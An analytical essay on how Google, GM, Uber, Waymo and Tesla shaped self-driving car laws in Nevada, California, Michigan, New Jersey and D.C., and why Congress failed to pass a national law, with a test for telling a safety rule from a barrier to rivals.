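Carmakers feared that if Google's equipment failed on a car they had built, injured people would sue them. Dickenson (2012), an analyst for the Assembly's appropriations committee, recorded that carmakers' associations and a group called Consumer Alert opposed the bill for this reason and because the cars might collect large amounts of data about consumers. The transportation committee passed the bill on condition that work continue on limiting carmakers' liability, IT World Canada reported. But trial lawyers, a powerful lobby in California, persuaded legislators to keep the carmakers liable.

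The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, whose members made 77% of American car and light-truck sales, was still unhappy on the day the bill became law. Consumer Watchdog's *Drive Toward Autonomous Cars Shouldn't Be So Automatic, Critics Warn* reports a statement in which the Alliance warned of "a bumpy road ahead" unless the state settled liability in advance. The incumbents had lost that argument to the trial lawyers. Google, the entrant behind the bill, mainly needed the bill to survive the dispute.

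Google wanted the law to allow cars with no one inside. The April version of SB 1298 explicitly allowed them under certain conditions (Cornwell 2012, *Bill Analysis*). Howard Posner, who analysed the bill for the Assembly's transportation committee, argued that legislators should wait until the technology could handle driving alone. He recalled being told that Padilla didn't want to wait, "which in my mind meant Google was not willing to do that". Google's representative told the committee that if legislators removed driverless operation from the bill, they would be telling companies to take the technology elsewhere (Consumer Watchdog, *Google Says California Legislators Could Drive Away Robotic Cars*). Padilla maintained that his own office made the decisions.

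The legislature postponed the question. The final statute allowed testing with a driver in the seat and gave the California DMV until the start of 2015 to write rules for public use. It also let the DMV impose extra requirements on cars without a driver. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill at Google's headquarters in September 2012.

### Federal officials and other states

During these campaigns Google also got to know federal officials at NHTSA. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Enlisted Obama Officials to Lobby States on Driverless Cars*, which draws on emails and government records, counts at least two dozen meetings between 2011 and 2016. At the first, in October 2011, agency officials rode in Google's cars on a Washington-area parkway. Three months later Levandowski was sending Ron Medford, NHTSA's deputy head, updates on Google's lobbying in Hawaii and Florida. He also offered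 the agency's chief counsel contacts in Florida. Medford told Chris Urmson, the engineering chief of Google's self-driving car project, to call him directly any time, and went to work for Google soon afterwards.

In 2013 a White House adviser who expected to write the administration's policy on self-driving cars asked Google for its "top priorities".

The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, has much stronger evidence of Google's access to officials than of what that access achieved. It does not identify a clause in any state's law that changed because a federal official intervened. It counts NHTSA's 2013 policy statement as an important win for Google, but that statement advised states against allowing self-driving cars on public roads except for testing. Google had a clearer success in February 2016, when NHTSA largely accepted the company's view that a computer could count as the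 "driver" under federal law, although this did not change the federal design standards or state laws.

Legislators elsewhere borrowed from both laws. Nevada's DMV noted in February 2012 that a new bill in Hawaii strongly resembled AB 511, and predicted that other states would keep using Nevada as a template. The Eno Center found that Tennessee had copied some sections of its 2016 law word for word from California's. Such copying could spread the California provisions Google had opposed along with those it had supported.

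Many state legislatures were slow to authorise self-driving cars. By 2015, only four states and Washington, D.C., had passed laws to do so (Gosselin, 2015, *Navigating the Policy Landscape to Bring Autonomous Vehicle Legislation to Your State*). In the previous session, 18 states had considered such a law but rejected it or let it drop.

### Were the cars illegal in the first place?

Google began its campaign believing that its self-driving cars were illegal, which was probably wrong. While the Nevada legislature was still considering AB 511, Calo (2011) wrote in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars* that a car should be free to drive itself unless a law forbade it, and that the bill would only remove any doubt.

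Smith (2014), in *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States*, started from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited, and searched for a prohibition in the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, federal regulations and the vehicle codes of the fifty states. The Convention requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times, but Smith thought that a person able to intervene would probably satisfy this. He found little in the federal regulations to prevent automated driving. State codes are written for human drivers, and New York's requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, but Smith concluded that in general the codes probably did not forbid a computer to drive.

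"Probably" was little reassurance to a company planning to invest heavily. Smith thought that existing law might still discourage the cars or complicate their use. Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?* reproduces his comments that the answer depended on interpretation and enforcement. Whether officials found that the law already allowed the technology would depend on whether they liked it. Even officials who liked it might have changed their minds after a fatal crash.

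Smith's argument is also weaker for a car with nobody inside to intervene. The new laws therefore mattered more to Google for the service it hoped to sell one day than for the tests it was already running.

In return, Google accepted new duties. It had driven its first 140,000 miles without a bond, a test licence or a list of approved roads. Smith later argued that laws specific to self-driving cars make the rules more onerous and may be unnecessary. He told the Las Vegas Sun that it wasn't clear that passing a law had led to more testing anywhere. Goldwater told the paper that Nevada's law had brought "tremendous economic impact". By November 2015 the state had licensed four companies besides Google.

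Google's approach differed from Uber's regulatory entrepreneurship because Google had no customers who could defend its cars. It offered legislators test rides and the prospect of jobs, and it offered officials expertise they could not easily find elsewhere. By approaching them early, Google could explain the technology before its opponents had organised and suggest the definitions that others would then have to debate.

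### Where Google's influence ended

The California law that Google had sought soon became an obstacle for the company. It bars companies from putting self-driving cars into public use until the DMV approves their applications. Before 2012, a company could at least have argued that an empty car was legal, but afterwards it had to wait for the DMV to write the rules.

The DMV missed its deadline by almost a year. Its draft of December 2015 required every car to have a licensed driver ready to take over, and put off driverless cars to "subsequent regulatory packages", as quoted in LexisNexis' *Regulation of self driving cars headed for the fast lane*. The draft ruled out public use of the prototype Google had announced in 2014, which had no steering wheel or pedals. Google said it was gravely disappointed. It had long argued that human intervention would make driving less safe, whereas Toyota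 and several suppliers were working on cars that would hand control back to a person when something went wrong. Urmson said Google would keep working with the DMV.

The final rules took effect in April 2018, more than three years after the deadline, and allowed both testing and public use with nobody in the car. To test driverless cars, a company needed a permit, a communication link between the car and a remote operator, and a plan for how police and other emergency crews should deal with the car. It also had to certify that the car met federal safety standards or had an exemption from them. Google's sister company Waymo received the first permit for driverless testing that October.

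Google's side eventually got what it had wanted in 2012, but it is hard to say how much its own lobbying contributed. The technology had improved since then. By March 2017, 27 companies were testing in California, and many of them had reason to want the same change. Meanwhile, Arizona was inviting companies to test there without a special permit.

The two states have since diverged. In 2017 Nevada's legislature cut back the authority it had given its DMV six years earlier, and Justia's *2020 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2020) shows that the department may no longer add its own requirements. California has added duties for companies that run cars without a human inside. Since July 2026, these companies have had to maintain an emergency telephone line for police and fire crews and fit each car with a device for speaking to a remote operator.

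Google had been most persuasive about definitions, such as what counts as an autonomous vehicle and who counts as its operator. Officials needed these definitions and knew few other people who could supply them. But California's DMV was not willing to take Google's word on whether an empty car was safe enough for the public, because it would have to defend its decision after any serious crash.

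## When have companies used self-driving rules against their rivals?

Google had asked states to allow self-driving cars on the road, but General Motors (GM) wanted a law that also determined who could sell them. In December 2016 Michigan passed the SAVE Act, which authorised a company to carry the public in driverless cars only if it was a "motor vehicle manufacturer". GM met this condition, while Waymo and Uber were developing self-driving cars but made no cars of their own. GM behaved as economic theory predicts an incumbent will, but several other carmakers did not.

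### Michigan's SAVE Act

Under the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill No. 996* (2016), a company that is not a manufacturer "may not participate in a SAVE project", the Act's name for an authorised robotaxi service. A manufacturer could certify its own eligibility, draw the boundaries of its service area and start as soon as it notified the state. It had to insure every car, record incidents, send summaries to the state and to NHTSA, and accept liability when the automated system was at fault. The Act did not require anyone outside the company to check how well the cars drove.

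A company counted as a manufacturer only if it had made and distributed vehicles in the United States that met federal safety standards, and had given NHTSA its details. GM had done so for decades. In March 2016 it had announced that it would buy Cruise, a self-driving start-up, which could then operate inside a qualifying company. In their critique *The SAVe Act*, antitrust lawyers Lange, Licht and colleagues (2017) observed that carmakers were buying the kind of developer that such laws would exclude if it stayed independent.

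Michigan's transportation director, Kirk Steudle, told Fortune that GM and other carmakers had developed the legislation and presented it to his department and to the senator who introduced it (Korosec 2016, *Michigan Just Passed the Most Permissive Self-Driving Car Laws in the Country*). Google and Uber complained that the wording seemed to shut them out, and legislators changed a companion bill, SB 995, in response.

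SB 995 offered outsiders two ways in, which the Michigan Legislature's *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing* (2017) sets out. A robotaxi network could operate outside a SAVE project if a manufacturer supplied or controlled its cars. Alternatively, a technology company could itself count as a manufacturer if it had:

- made automated vehicles in the United States that met federal safety standards;
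- driven at least one million miles on public roads in automated mode, with a test driver;
- obtained $10 million of insurance or an equivalent bond.

Waymo had already driven more than 2.5 million miles, according to Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars*. A newer developer would have found the required mileage much harder to reach, and it was far more than the 10,000 miles Nevada had required in 2012. The concession therefore suited Waymo, the strongest entrant, but did little for weaker ones. Even Waymo could not be sure it qualified, since it was debatable whether a company that fitted its equipment to other firms' cars had "manufactured" them.

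Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in self-driving law, could not tell what the compromise meant. His *Michigan's automated driving bills* (Robohub, 2016) listed several possible readings of the Senate's version. The bill might let any company run a robotaxi service, or require it to have a carmaker as a partner, or only require it to buy its cars from one. It might legalize automated driving in general, or only in research and in these networks. It might let cities tax and regulate only the services with no carmaker involved. The confusion arose partly because the bill defined a "network" by its "participating fleet" and a "participating fleet" by its network. The House then made small changes, but Smith told Fortune in December that the laws were "still a mess".

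Steudle said Google and Uber were now comfortable that they could qualify. Uber told Fortune that SB 995 had fixed many of the problems, but the company still opposed the SAVE Act's "anti-tech protectionist elements" and did not want other states to copy the package. GM had less reason to mind the confusion because it qualified under any reading of the rules.

Some of the package helped everybody. SB 995 repealed a 2013 ban on automated driving outside research and testing, and it stopped cities from imposing their own fees or rules on robotaxi networks until the end of 2022. It also included immunity for carmakers from liability when another company modifies their vehicles without consent, a protection they had sought in Nevada and California. Michigan extended that immunity to makers of automated driving systems.

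### The copies of 2017

Within weeks, legislators in other states introduced similar bills. *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested* (Lowy, 2017) counted five states (Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee), and Lange and colleagues added Oregon, whose bill defined a manufacturer more broadly. Harry Lightsey, a senior GM lobbyist, told Fox Business that he knew of at least ten states where the language was circulating.

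According to Lowy, the copies omitted Michigan's concession to technology companies. Fox Business reports the same about Tennessee's bill but says the Illinois bill treated a company with a million test miles as a manufacturer. Uber would have gained little under either account.

GM's stated argument, made by Lightsey, was that public acceptance would be critical and that one unsafe product on the roads could have very harmful repercussions. He had no objection to technology companies that could show they were responsible and accountable. William Lamberth, who sponsored the Tennessee bill, said that carmakers put a vehicle through many tests before selling it, and that a technology company could always find a carmaker to work with.

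Lightsey also told the Associated Press, "These bills aren't being introduced at GM's urging." Several of the legislators involved contradicted him. Michael Zalewski of Illinois said GM had approached him, citing its success in Michigan and the importance of the Chicago market. William Ferguson of Maryland said he introduced his bill at GM's urging, partly in the hope that the company would expand a transmission plant near Baltimore. After reporters asked GM about the plant, Ferguson clarified that the company had made no explicit promise. In Colorado, Faith Winter said legislators had turned GM down because they didn't want to "pick winners and losers".

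The legislators' accounts are more convincing than the denial. The legislators came from different states and both parties, and the sponsors among them had little to gain by saying a company had brought them their bill.

Other carmakers did not support GM's bills. Ford and Volvo joined Waymo, Uber and Lyft in a coalition that opposed them. Audi and its parent, Volkswagen, had a different concern, which was that the bills covered only fully self-driving cars in ride-sharing fleets. Audi was about to launch a car that drove itself part of the time but needed a driver ready to take over. Audi's head of government affairs said that GM had so far refused to modify the bills. When Arizona officials called the companies together to discuss GM's proposal, every company except GM opposed it, according to Bob Worsley, who chaired the state senate's transportation committee.

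Lange and colleagues found that by early April 2017 Michigan was still the only state that had enacted a version of the restriction. In Tennessee, the restriction may have been a starting point for negotiation. Mark Green, the Senate sponsor there, said that the disputed wording "is there now to get people to join the discussion".

### How to tell a safety rule from a barrier

A sound rule can still hurt a rival or have selfish supporters, so it is more useful to examine the rule itself. One test is whether it sets a performance goal that any company may try to meet, or names a technology or a type of company. The other is whether there is evidence that whatever it excludes is more dangerous.

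A rule that names a technology or a type of company needs good evidence, because it shuts out alternatives that might have been just as safe. Seat-belt laws name a technology, but they are justified because the evidence for seat belts is overwhelming.

The SAVE Act does badly on both counts, because it named a type of company and set no standard of driving. GM could fairly reply that carmakers have long experience of testing vehicles, and that a SAVE project at least guaranteed that someone with money would be liable for a crash. But the second benefit came from the Act's insurance and liability clauses, which legislators could have applied to any operator without weakening them.

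The evidence did not favour carmakers either. NHTSA knew of no evidence that did when it advised states against such limits in 2017, and Lange and colleagues pointed to evidence that favoured technology companies. Reports that eleven companies filed in California for 2016 showed that technology companies had driven hundreds of thousands more autonomous miles than carmakers, and that their test drivers had taken over much less often. Takeovers are a weak measure of safety, since a company that tests on quiet roads will have fewer of them, but the figures gave legislators no reason to believe that Waymo was more dangerous than the carmakers.

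The same lawyers suspected that two smaller clauses also favoured GM. One required automatic crash notification, which GM already sold as OnStar. Another, in some versions, required a manufacturer to have "distributed" its vehicles, which a court might take to mean selling them through dealers. That reading would have excluded Tesla, which sells directly to customers. Crash notification has an obvious safety purpose, but a requirement to use dealers does not.

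### New Jersey's sensor bill

Tesla now faces a more difficult case in New Jersey. The New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) would set up a three-year pilot programme for fully autonomous vehicles. Each vehicle would need cameras and "two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, so that the car can avoid them while stopping safely. According to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla's Robotaxi with one line about sensors*, in practice this means radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. No other state has such a requirement in law. Waymo's cars already carry all three kinds of sensor, whereas Tesla's robotaxis have only cameras.

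State senator Andrew Zwicker, a physicist, is the main sponsor of New Jersey's bill S. 1677. He sponsored it after riding in a Waymo in Phoenix, Electrek reports, and says it is "not anti-Tesla". Tesla calls the bill "anti-competitive favoritism" on its campaign page, *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, and asks for a technology-neutral version based on outcomes.

Tesla overstates its case in places. It says the bill specifically bans Tesla, but the text names no company, and Tesla could comply by adding sensors. It also says the bill has no pathway for commercial service, but a company could carry paying passengers without a driver once the state authorised it.

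That pathway is narrow for every company, which counts against the idea that the bill is meant to help Waymo. Robotaxis could run only on designated highways, and no vehicle in the pilot could enter a school zone or a construction zone. Before removing the human driver, a company would have to complete 50,000 miles on New Jersey's public roads without causing a major incident. Miles driven elsewhere would not count, including Waymo's millions of miles in other states.

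The sensor clause is partly a performance goal and partly a list of equipment. A pure performance rule would require a car to keep avoiding obstacles until it stops if its cameras fail, and would let the company choose how. Tesla might then try a second, independent set of cameras. Legislators have reason to be sceptical of that, because fog or glare could defeat both sets at once, while radar fails for different reasons. This is a sensible argument for a second kind of sensor, but it does not explain why the bill requires a third, which would make even a car with cameras and lidar illegal if it lacked radar.

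Neither side has offered the crash evidence that could settle the question. The bill comes with no figures showing that camera-only robotaxis crash more often. On its page, Tesla cites New Jersey's 578 traffic deaths last year and blames most serious crashes on human error, which supports self-driving cars in general but not cars without radar. The clause has a plausible safety purpose that the SAVE Act's definition lacked, but the bill's sponsors have not yet shown that the clause needs to be so specific.

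The bill has not moved far. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists its last action as a referral to the Senate's budget committee on 11 May 2026. In July, legislators expected to vote later in the year, according to *Elon Musk's Stubborn Insistence on Cameras Could Get Tesla's Robotaxis Banned* (Gil, 2026).

### Uber's mixed networks

Uber gave up building its own self-driving cars in 2020 and now works with more than 25 companies that build them. It wants the law to require any service that offers driverless rides to offer human drivers too, an arrangement it calls a hybrid network. Uber already has those drivers, but Waymo, which sells rides through its own app in most of its cities, would have to recruit them or put its cars on another company's platform.

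The most detailed proposal was in New Jersey. An Uber lobbyist circulated language that would have required human drivers to complete 85% of the rides on any platform with driverless cars for three years, according to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). Waymo provides more than 500,000 rides a week. If the rule applied everywhere Waymo operates, the company would need human drivers to provide about 2.8 million more rides a week to keep its present service legal. As of July 2026, the language was not in the New Jersey bill.

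Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) gives the public case for hybrid networks, and little of it is about crashes. The company estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, and says gradual change would give drivers time to adapt. Some passengers need help getting into a car or folding a wheelchair. Robotaxis may have to stop in storms and blackouts, and Uber serves 8,000 American cities where it does not expect them to be practical in the foreseeable future.

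Uber reports that drivers' hourly earnings fell last year in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where they compete with robotaxi-only services, but held steady in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where Uber's app also offers robotaxis. But these are Uber's own figures, and the cities differ in many other ways, including how many robotaxis they have.

An 85% quota fails as a safety rule because it sets no standard for driving and instead specifies Uber's business model. It excludes services without human drivers, though Uber itself writes that "nowhere is the case for autonomy stronger than safety". If that is right, forcing people to take most of their rides with human drivers would make travel more dangerous. In The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*, Greg Rogers of the think tank Innovation Majority calls the plan an attempt at "regulatory capture".

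Hybrid networks might still be good social policy. Protecting drivers' incomes and serving disabled passengers are legitimate aims, and many people with no financial stake in Uber would support them. But a city can pursue those aims directly, without dictating how a company organises its app.

In May 2026 Charles Allen, who chairs the D.C. Council's transportation committee, introduced a bill to allow commercial driverless service in Washington, D.C. Waymo supported the bill. Uber lobbied against it, arguing that it would give Waymo a monopoly, and asked the city to require hybrid networks. According to Ride AI's *uber vs waymo fight*, Waymo replied that it had no objection to hybrid networks, only to a law that imposed one model on everybody.

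Waymo's position was also partly self-interested. The original bill would have charged $1 million to apply and another $5 million for a permit, and critics said that only the biggest companies could afford it. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes how Allen's revised version of November cut the application fee to $15,000 and replaced the $5 million with $750 per vehicle. The per-vehicle fee comes to $150,000 for the maximum fleet of 200 cars. The original fees would have hurt smaller rivals much more than Waymo, though Waymo's support for the earlier bill does not prove that it wanted them.

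The revised bill also addressed many of the problems Uber had raised. It would have funded retraining for displaced drivers, given rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively, and required a fifth of each fleet to be wheelchair-accessible by 2034. Operators would also have had to spread their cars across all eight of the city's wards. Rogers does not list a hybrid requirement among the bill's terms.

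The committee voted the bill down on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Companies may still only test in the District, with an operator in the car (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026, *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*). Uber did not get the mixed networks it wanted, but its rival still cannot offer driverless rides in the city, which for now helps Uber nearly as much. It is unclear how much Uber contributed to the bill's defeat. Unions opposed the bill too, and *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes activists and council members worried about jobs and public safety.

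### The driver-assistance gap

A definition can also favour a company by leaving its product out. Engineers grade automation on a scale published by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises constantly. At Level 4 it drives without human supervision in certain conditions, and at Level 5 it does so in all conditions. Most self-driving laws apply only above Level 2. In 2012 Nevada's exemption for driver aids mainly protected established carmakers. Today critics most often name Tesla, because it sells Level 2 systems under names such as "Full Self Driving".

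Under the New Jersey bill's definitions, the rules for a Tesla depend on whether a person supervises it. The bill would keep Tesla's camera-only robotaxi off the road, but customers could still buy a Tesla that steers itself with cameras alone, as long as a person supervises. For supervised cars, the bill requires only a written explanation of the system's abilities and limits, and bans marketing that implies the car can drive itself. Waymo would need state approval, $5 million of insurance and 50,000 supervised miles before it could remove the driver, while Tesla could keep improving its software in customers' cars without meeting any of these requirements.

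Brooks (2026), who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told a House subcommittee in January that the draft SELF DRIVE Act would write this "Level 2 Loophole" into national law. The draft covered only Level 3 and above. At Level 3 the car drives itself but may signal a person to take over. Brooks argued that drivers at Levels 2 and 3 have much the same job, since both must be ready to take control within seconds. He wants effective driver monitoring and federal performance standards for both levels, and warned that other carmakers were preparing to follow Tesla. Congress had still not passed a self-driving law by July, Axios reported.

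Regulators have reasonable grounds for treating the two kinds of system differently. A supervised car has a licensed driver who can correct its mistakes and whom the police can fine. If every car with lane-keeping needed a testing permit, regulators would have to deal with a large share of the new cars on sale. The distinction also depends on who is watching the road, which matters for safety, rather than on which company made the car, so it does better on the first part of the test than the SAVE Act or Uber's quota.

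The second part is harder to apply because here it depends on whether the design that escapes the rules is more dangerous. Brooks testified that Level 2 systems have been implicated in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than all the higher levels combined. But these are totals, and there are vastly more Level 2 cars on the road. NHTSA already collects reports of certain crashes involving Level 2 and higher-level systems, but a fair comparison would also need the miles each kind of system has driven on similar roads.

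## Why has Congress struggled to pass a national self-driving law?

In early 2017, General Motors tried to keep Waymo and Uber out of the robotaxi business in one state after another, but all three companies wanted the same federal law. The House of Representatives passed it by voice vote that September, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill a month later without opposition, but the full Senate never voted on it. Bob Latta, the Ohio Republican who introduced the House bill, tried again in 2021 and in February 2026, but Congress still has not passed a national self-driving law.

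### What the 2017 bills would have done

The House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would have ended states' freedom to write their own rules for automated vehicles where no federal standard exists. Its text, in the Congressional Record's *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017), barred states and cities from keeping any rule on the "design, construction, or performance" of these vehicles unless it was identical to a federal standard. NHTSA had no standard for automated driving, so states would have had to stop regulating how well the cars drove before any federal rule replaced theirs.

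The bill would have let states keep their authority over registration, licensing, insurance, crash investigations and traffic, unless a rule was an "unreasonable restriction" on a vehicle's design or performance. If a city had closed a street to driverless cars, a company might have argued that this restricted performance, even if the city considered it a traffic rule. People injured in a crash could still have sued, because the bill preserved common-law claims.

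Both bills would also have raised the limit on exemptions from federal standards, which was 2,500 vehicles a year. The table compares that limit with those in the House bill, the U.S. Senate's *AV START Act* (2017) as introduced, and the committee's version of that act, which the law firm Steptoe summarised in *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee's AV START Act Advances*.

| Version | First year | Second year | Third year |
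|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| House bill, as passed | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Senate bill, as introduced | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Senate bill, after committee | 15,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

The House bill would have allowed one manufacturer 175,000 exempt vehicles over three years, compared with 7,500 under a single exemption today. The House limits covered all of a manufacturer's exemptions together, while the Senate bill limited each model separately, so a company with three models could have had three times as many exempt vehicles as a company with one.

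In return, companies would have had to report on safety. The House bill gave NHTSA two years to write a rule requiring each developer to certify how it was addressing safety and to supply test results. But the agency could not have made companies delay testing or deployment until it had reviewed these certifications. A company could have filed its report and started a service the same day, although NHTSA could still have ordered recalls. The bill also required the agency to begin work on its first new or updated standard within 18 months, but set no deadline for finishing it.

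The House bill would have barred NHTSA from granting most exemptions from crash-protection standards until a year after the agency had issued both the reporting rule and a plan for future standards. The drafters made this benefit to industry wait for federal action, but they did not do the same with preemption.

### Why the rivals agreed

Uber and Waymo wrote a joint letter in March 2018 urging the Senate to pass AV START. The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless-car makers want Congress to free them from state safety standards* (2018) quotes their argument that the bill would protect against a "patchwork of regulations" that could delay the technology. That same month, General Motors, Ford, Volkswagen, Toyota, Tesla and Lyft pressed Senate leaders for a vote.

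Carmakers and technology companies had fought in the states over who could enter the market, but the federal bills treated them alike, and carmakers gave up little. Since 2015 federal law had allowed public-road testing of vehicles that did not meet the standards, but only by manufacturers that had already made certified vehicles for the American market. GM later promoted nearly the same condition in Michigan. The House bill extended permission to test such vehicles to developers of automated driving systems and makers of their components. The higher exemption limits were most useful to companies that could build tens of thousands of vehicles, which in 2017 meant carmakers.

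Both groups stood to gain from preemption, because fifty different sets of design rules would burden any company that wanted to use the same vehicle across the country. The bills also left state laws on car dealers in place, which spared the sponsors a fight with the dealers, another group of incumbents. Some of those laws restrict Tesla's direct sales to customers, and the bills would not have changed that.

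Most of the sponsors came from carmaking states such as Michigan and Ohio and wanted the new industry to settle there. State officials were much less happy with the House bill, and groups representing governors, legislatures, and highway and motor vehicle officials sent two letters as it advanced, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption* (2017). These groups had little time to organise because the House passed the bill within about two months of its introduction, while Congress was preoccupied with a tax bill.

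### How the Senate bill failed

John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, hoped to get AV START through the Senate by unanimous consent before the end of 2017. Unanimous consent lets a bill pass without a recorded vote as long as no senator objects. The ordinary route can take days of debate and usually needs 60 votes, so a few senators could seriously hurt the bill's chances by objecting.

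The committee had already tried to make preemption more acceptable. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Advances Automated Vehicle Bill, "AV START"* explains that the committee dropped the "unreasonable restriction" test and instead preempted state rules on the subjects that companies would have to cover in safety evaluation reports to NHTSA. This gave the clause clearer limits, but it also meant that states would lose authority over any subject companies had to report on, even if NHTSA had set no standard for it.

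Five Democrats blocked the bill: Dianne Feinstein of California, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Tom Udall of New Mexico. In a letter to Thune and Peters on 14 March, they accepted that the technology needed a temporary framework until NHTSA could write standards for it, but objected that the bill would override state rules indefinitely, "even if federal safety standards are never developed" (Office of Senator Tom Udall, 2018).

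Their remedy was a sunset, a date on which preemption would expire. Companies that wanted to keep a single national rule would then have had a reason to help NHTSA finish its standards. Without an expiry date, they would have had the benefit from the first day and little reason to hurry. (The Trahan and Obernolte draft on AI has a limit of this kind.)

The five also wanted exemptions to be temporary and open to review, with limits for each company rather than each model. They said that in the meantime self-driving cars should be no more likely to crash than ordinary ones, and they asked for safety reports on partly automated cars, which the bill did not require.

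Four days after the five senators put their objections in a letter, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The death strengthened the case for delay, and consumer and safety groups promptly asked senators to wait until federal investigators had finished their work on this crash and another, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer and Safety Groups Urge Senators to Delay Consideration of AV START* (2018).

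Trial lawyers had a different complaint, about forced arbitration. A ride service's terms may require passengers to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The House bill and the original Senate bill preserved the right to sue under common law, but that right is worth much less to a passenger who has accepted such terms, so the lawyers wanted protection against them. They had already defeated the carmakers over liability in California in 2012, and they could help stop a bill in the Senate without winning a vote.

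Democrats worried about drivers' jobs and strongly opposed any language on trucking, so the sponsors mostly left trucks out. The House bill excluded tractor-trailers, buses and other large commercial vehicles, according to Steptoe's *House Bill Encourages Autonomous Vehicle Tech and Defines Federal Government's Role*. The original Senate bill covered only vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. Leaving trucks out removed one source of opposition, but it also left a large part of the industry to a later Congress.

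In July, safety groups opposed a plan to attach the bill to aviation legislation. Their *Letter to Senate on AV START Act* (2018) asked for tighter limits on exemptions and for minimum performance standards, including a "vision test" to show that a car could detect its surroundings. Feinstein said the sponsors had still not adequately dealt with her concerns about safety and preemption.

Thune's staff circulated a new draft in December 2018. It added timelines for federal standards, clarified the language on preemption and liability, and inserted the word "passenger" throughout to reassure truck drivers' supporters, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. Eno's *Comparative Print of Text of S. 1885, AV START Act* (2018) shows that the draft also had a new section on safety evaluation reports for partly automated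 vehicles. The five senators had asked for such reports in March, but Feinstein, Blumenthal and Markey still refused to support the bill. Some senators considered adding it to a year-end spending package, but a dispute over President Trump's border wall came to dominate those negotiations, and AV START expired when that Congress ended.

The Eno Center's account does not identify one decisive objection, and it may be impossible to identify one when a single senator can block a bill for any reason. The best candidate is preemption without standards. State officials had complained about it in 2017, the five senators put it first in their letter, and Feinstein was still complaining about it in July. The sponsors could settle other objections more easily, by leaving out trucks or adding a report. But they compromised on preemption too in December, and three of the five senators did not change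 their position. Perhaps the changes were too small, or by then the bill had too many different opponents for any one amendment to save it.

A supporter of the bill could fairly have argued that many states had little protection to give up. By July 2018, 29 states had laws on driverless cars, but many of these laws did little to restrict the companies. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposed the bill, told the Los Angeles Times that California's rules were "too weak already" and that Arizona had virtually none. California did require companies to report crashes and the times when a human took over. It therefore had more to lose than most states, which may help explain why Feinstein, one of its senators, led the opposition to a bill that many Californian companies wanted.

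The opponents were right to doubt that standards would come quickly. NHTSA had no timetable for them in 2018, and eight years later it still had no standard for automated driving. Statutory deadlines might have made NHTSA act faster, although agencies do miss such deadlines.

### The second attempt

Latta's 2021 bill never got out of committee. His 2026 version, H.R. 7390, is built around a *safety case*, a document in which a company argues, with evidence, that its automated system will not present an unreasonable risk of crashes or injuries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) lists what the document must contain:

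- the system's hardware and software, including its sensors and backups;
- the conditions in which it is designed to drive, such as certain roads, weather or times of day;
- the company's analysis of hazards, and the criteria it used to decide that performance was acceptable;
- an explanation of how the vehicle detects pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, obeys traffic laws, and stops safely when it can't continue.

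This requirement is more demanding than the 2017 certification, and it suits a technology that has no agreed test. A company that uses only cameras could make its case as freely as one with radar and lidar. But the company also chooses the criteria it judges itself by. The bill gives NHTSA until 30 September 2027 to turn the requirement into a formal safety standard. If the agency is late, it must explain why in a report to Congress. Recommendations for any further standards would follow within four years of enactment.

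Preemption could take effect before any of this happened. Once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, no state could prohibit it "in whole or in part" from selling the vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce. States would keep their traffic laws, registration, inspections, insurance rules and general consumer protection. It is unclear whether a state could still refuse a permit to carry passengers without a driver. The clause lists making, selling and importing vehicles but not operating them, so a court would probably have to decide whether refusing a permit was a partial prohibition.

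The bill would also stop states from requiring their own crash reports. Companies would instead report to a national database that state agencies could access under confidentiality rules. For at least the first five years, companies would have to report the miles their systems had driven, which are needed to compare crash rates. Regulators would gain better national data, but a state that wanted more detail about a crash could not use its own reporting rule to get it.

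A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11, whereas the 2017 bill had passed by voice vote. Members disagreed over whether companies should have to submit their safety cases. The bill as introduced requires a company to write a safety case but to submit it only if NHTSA asks, so the agency could read all of them or none. The 2017 House bill would have required companies to file their safety reports but barred NHTSA from delaying a vehicle while it read them. Under either bill, a company could put cars on the road, and a state could lose the power to object, before anyone outside the company had checked its safety claims.

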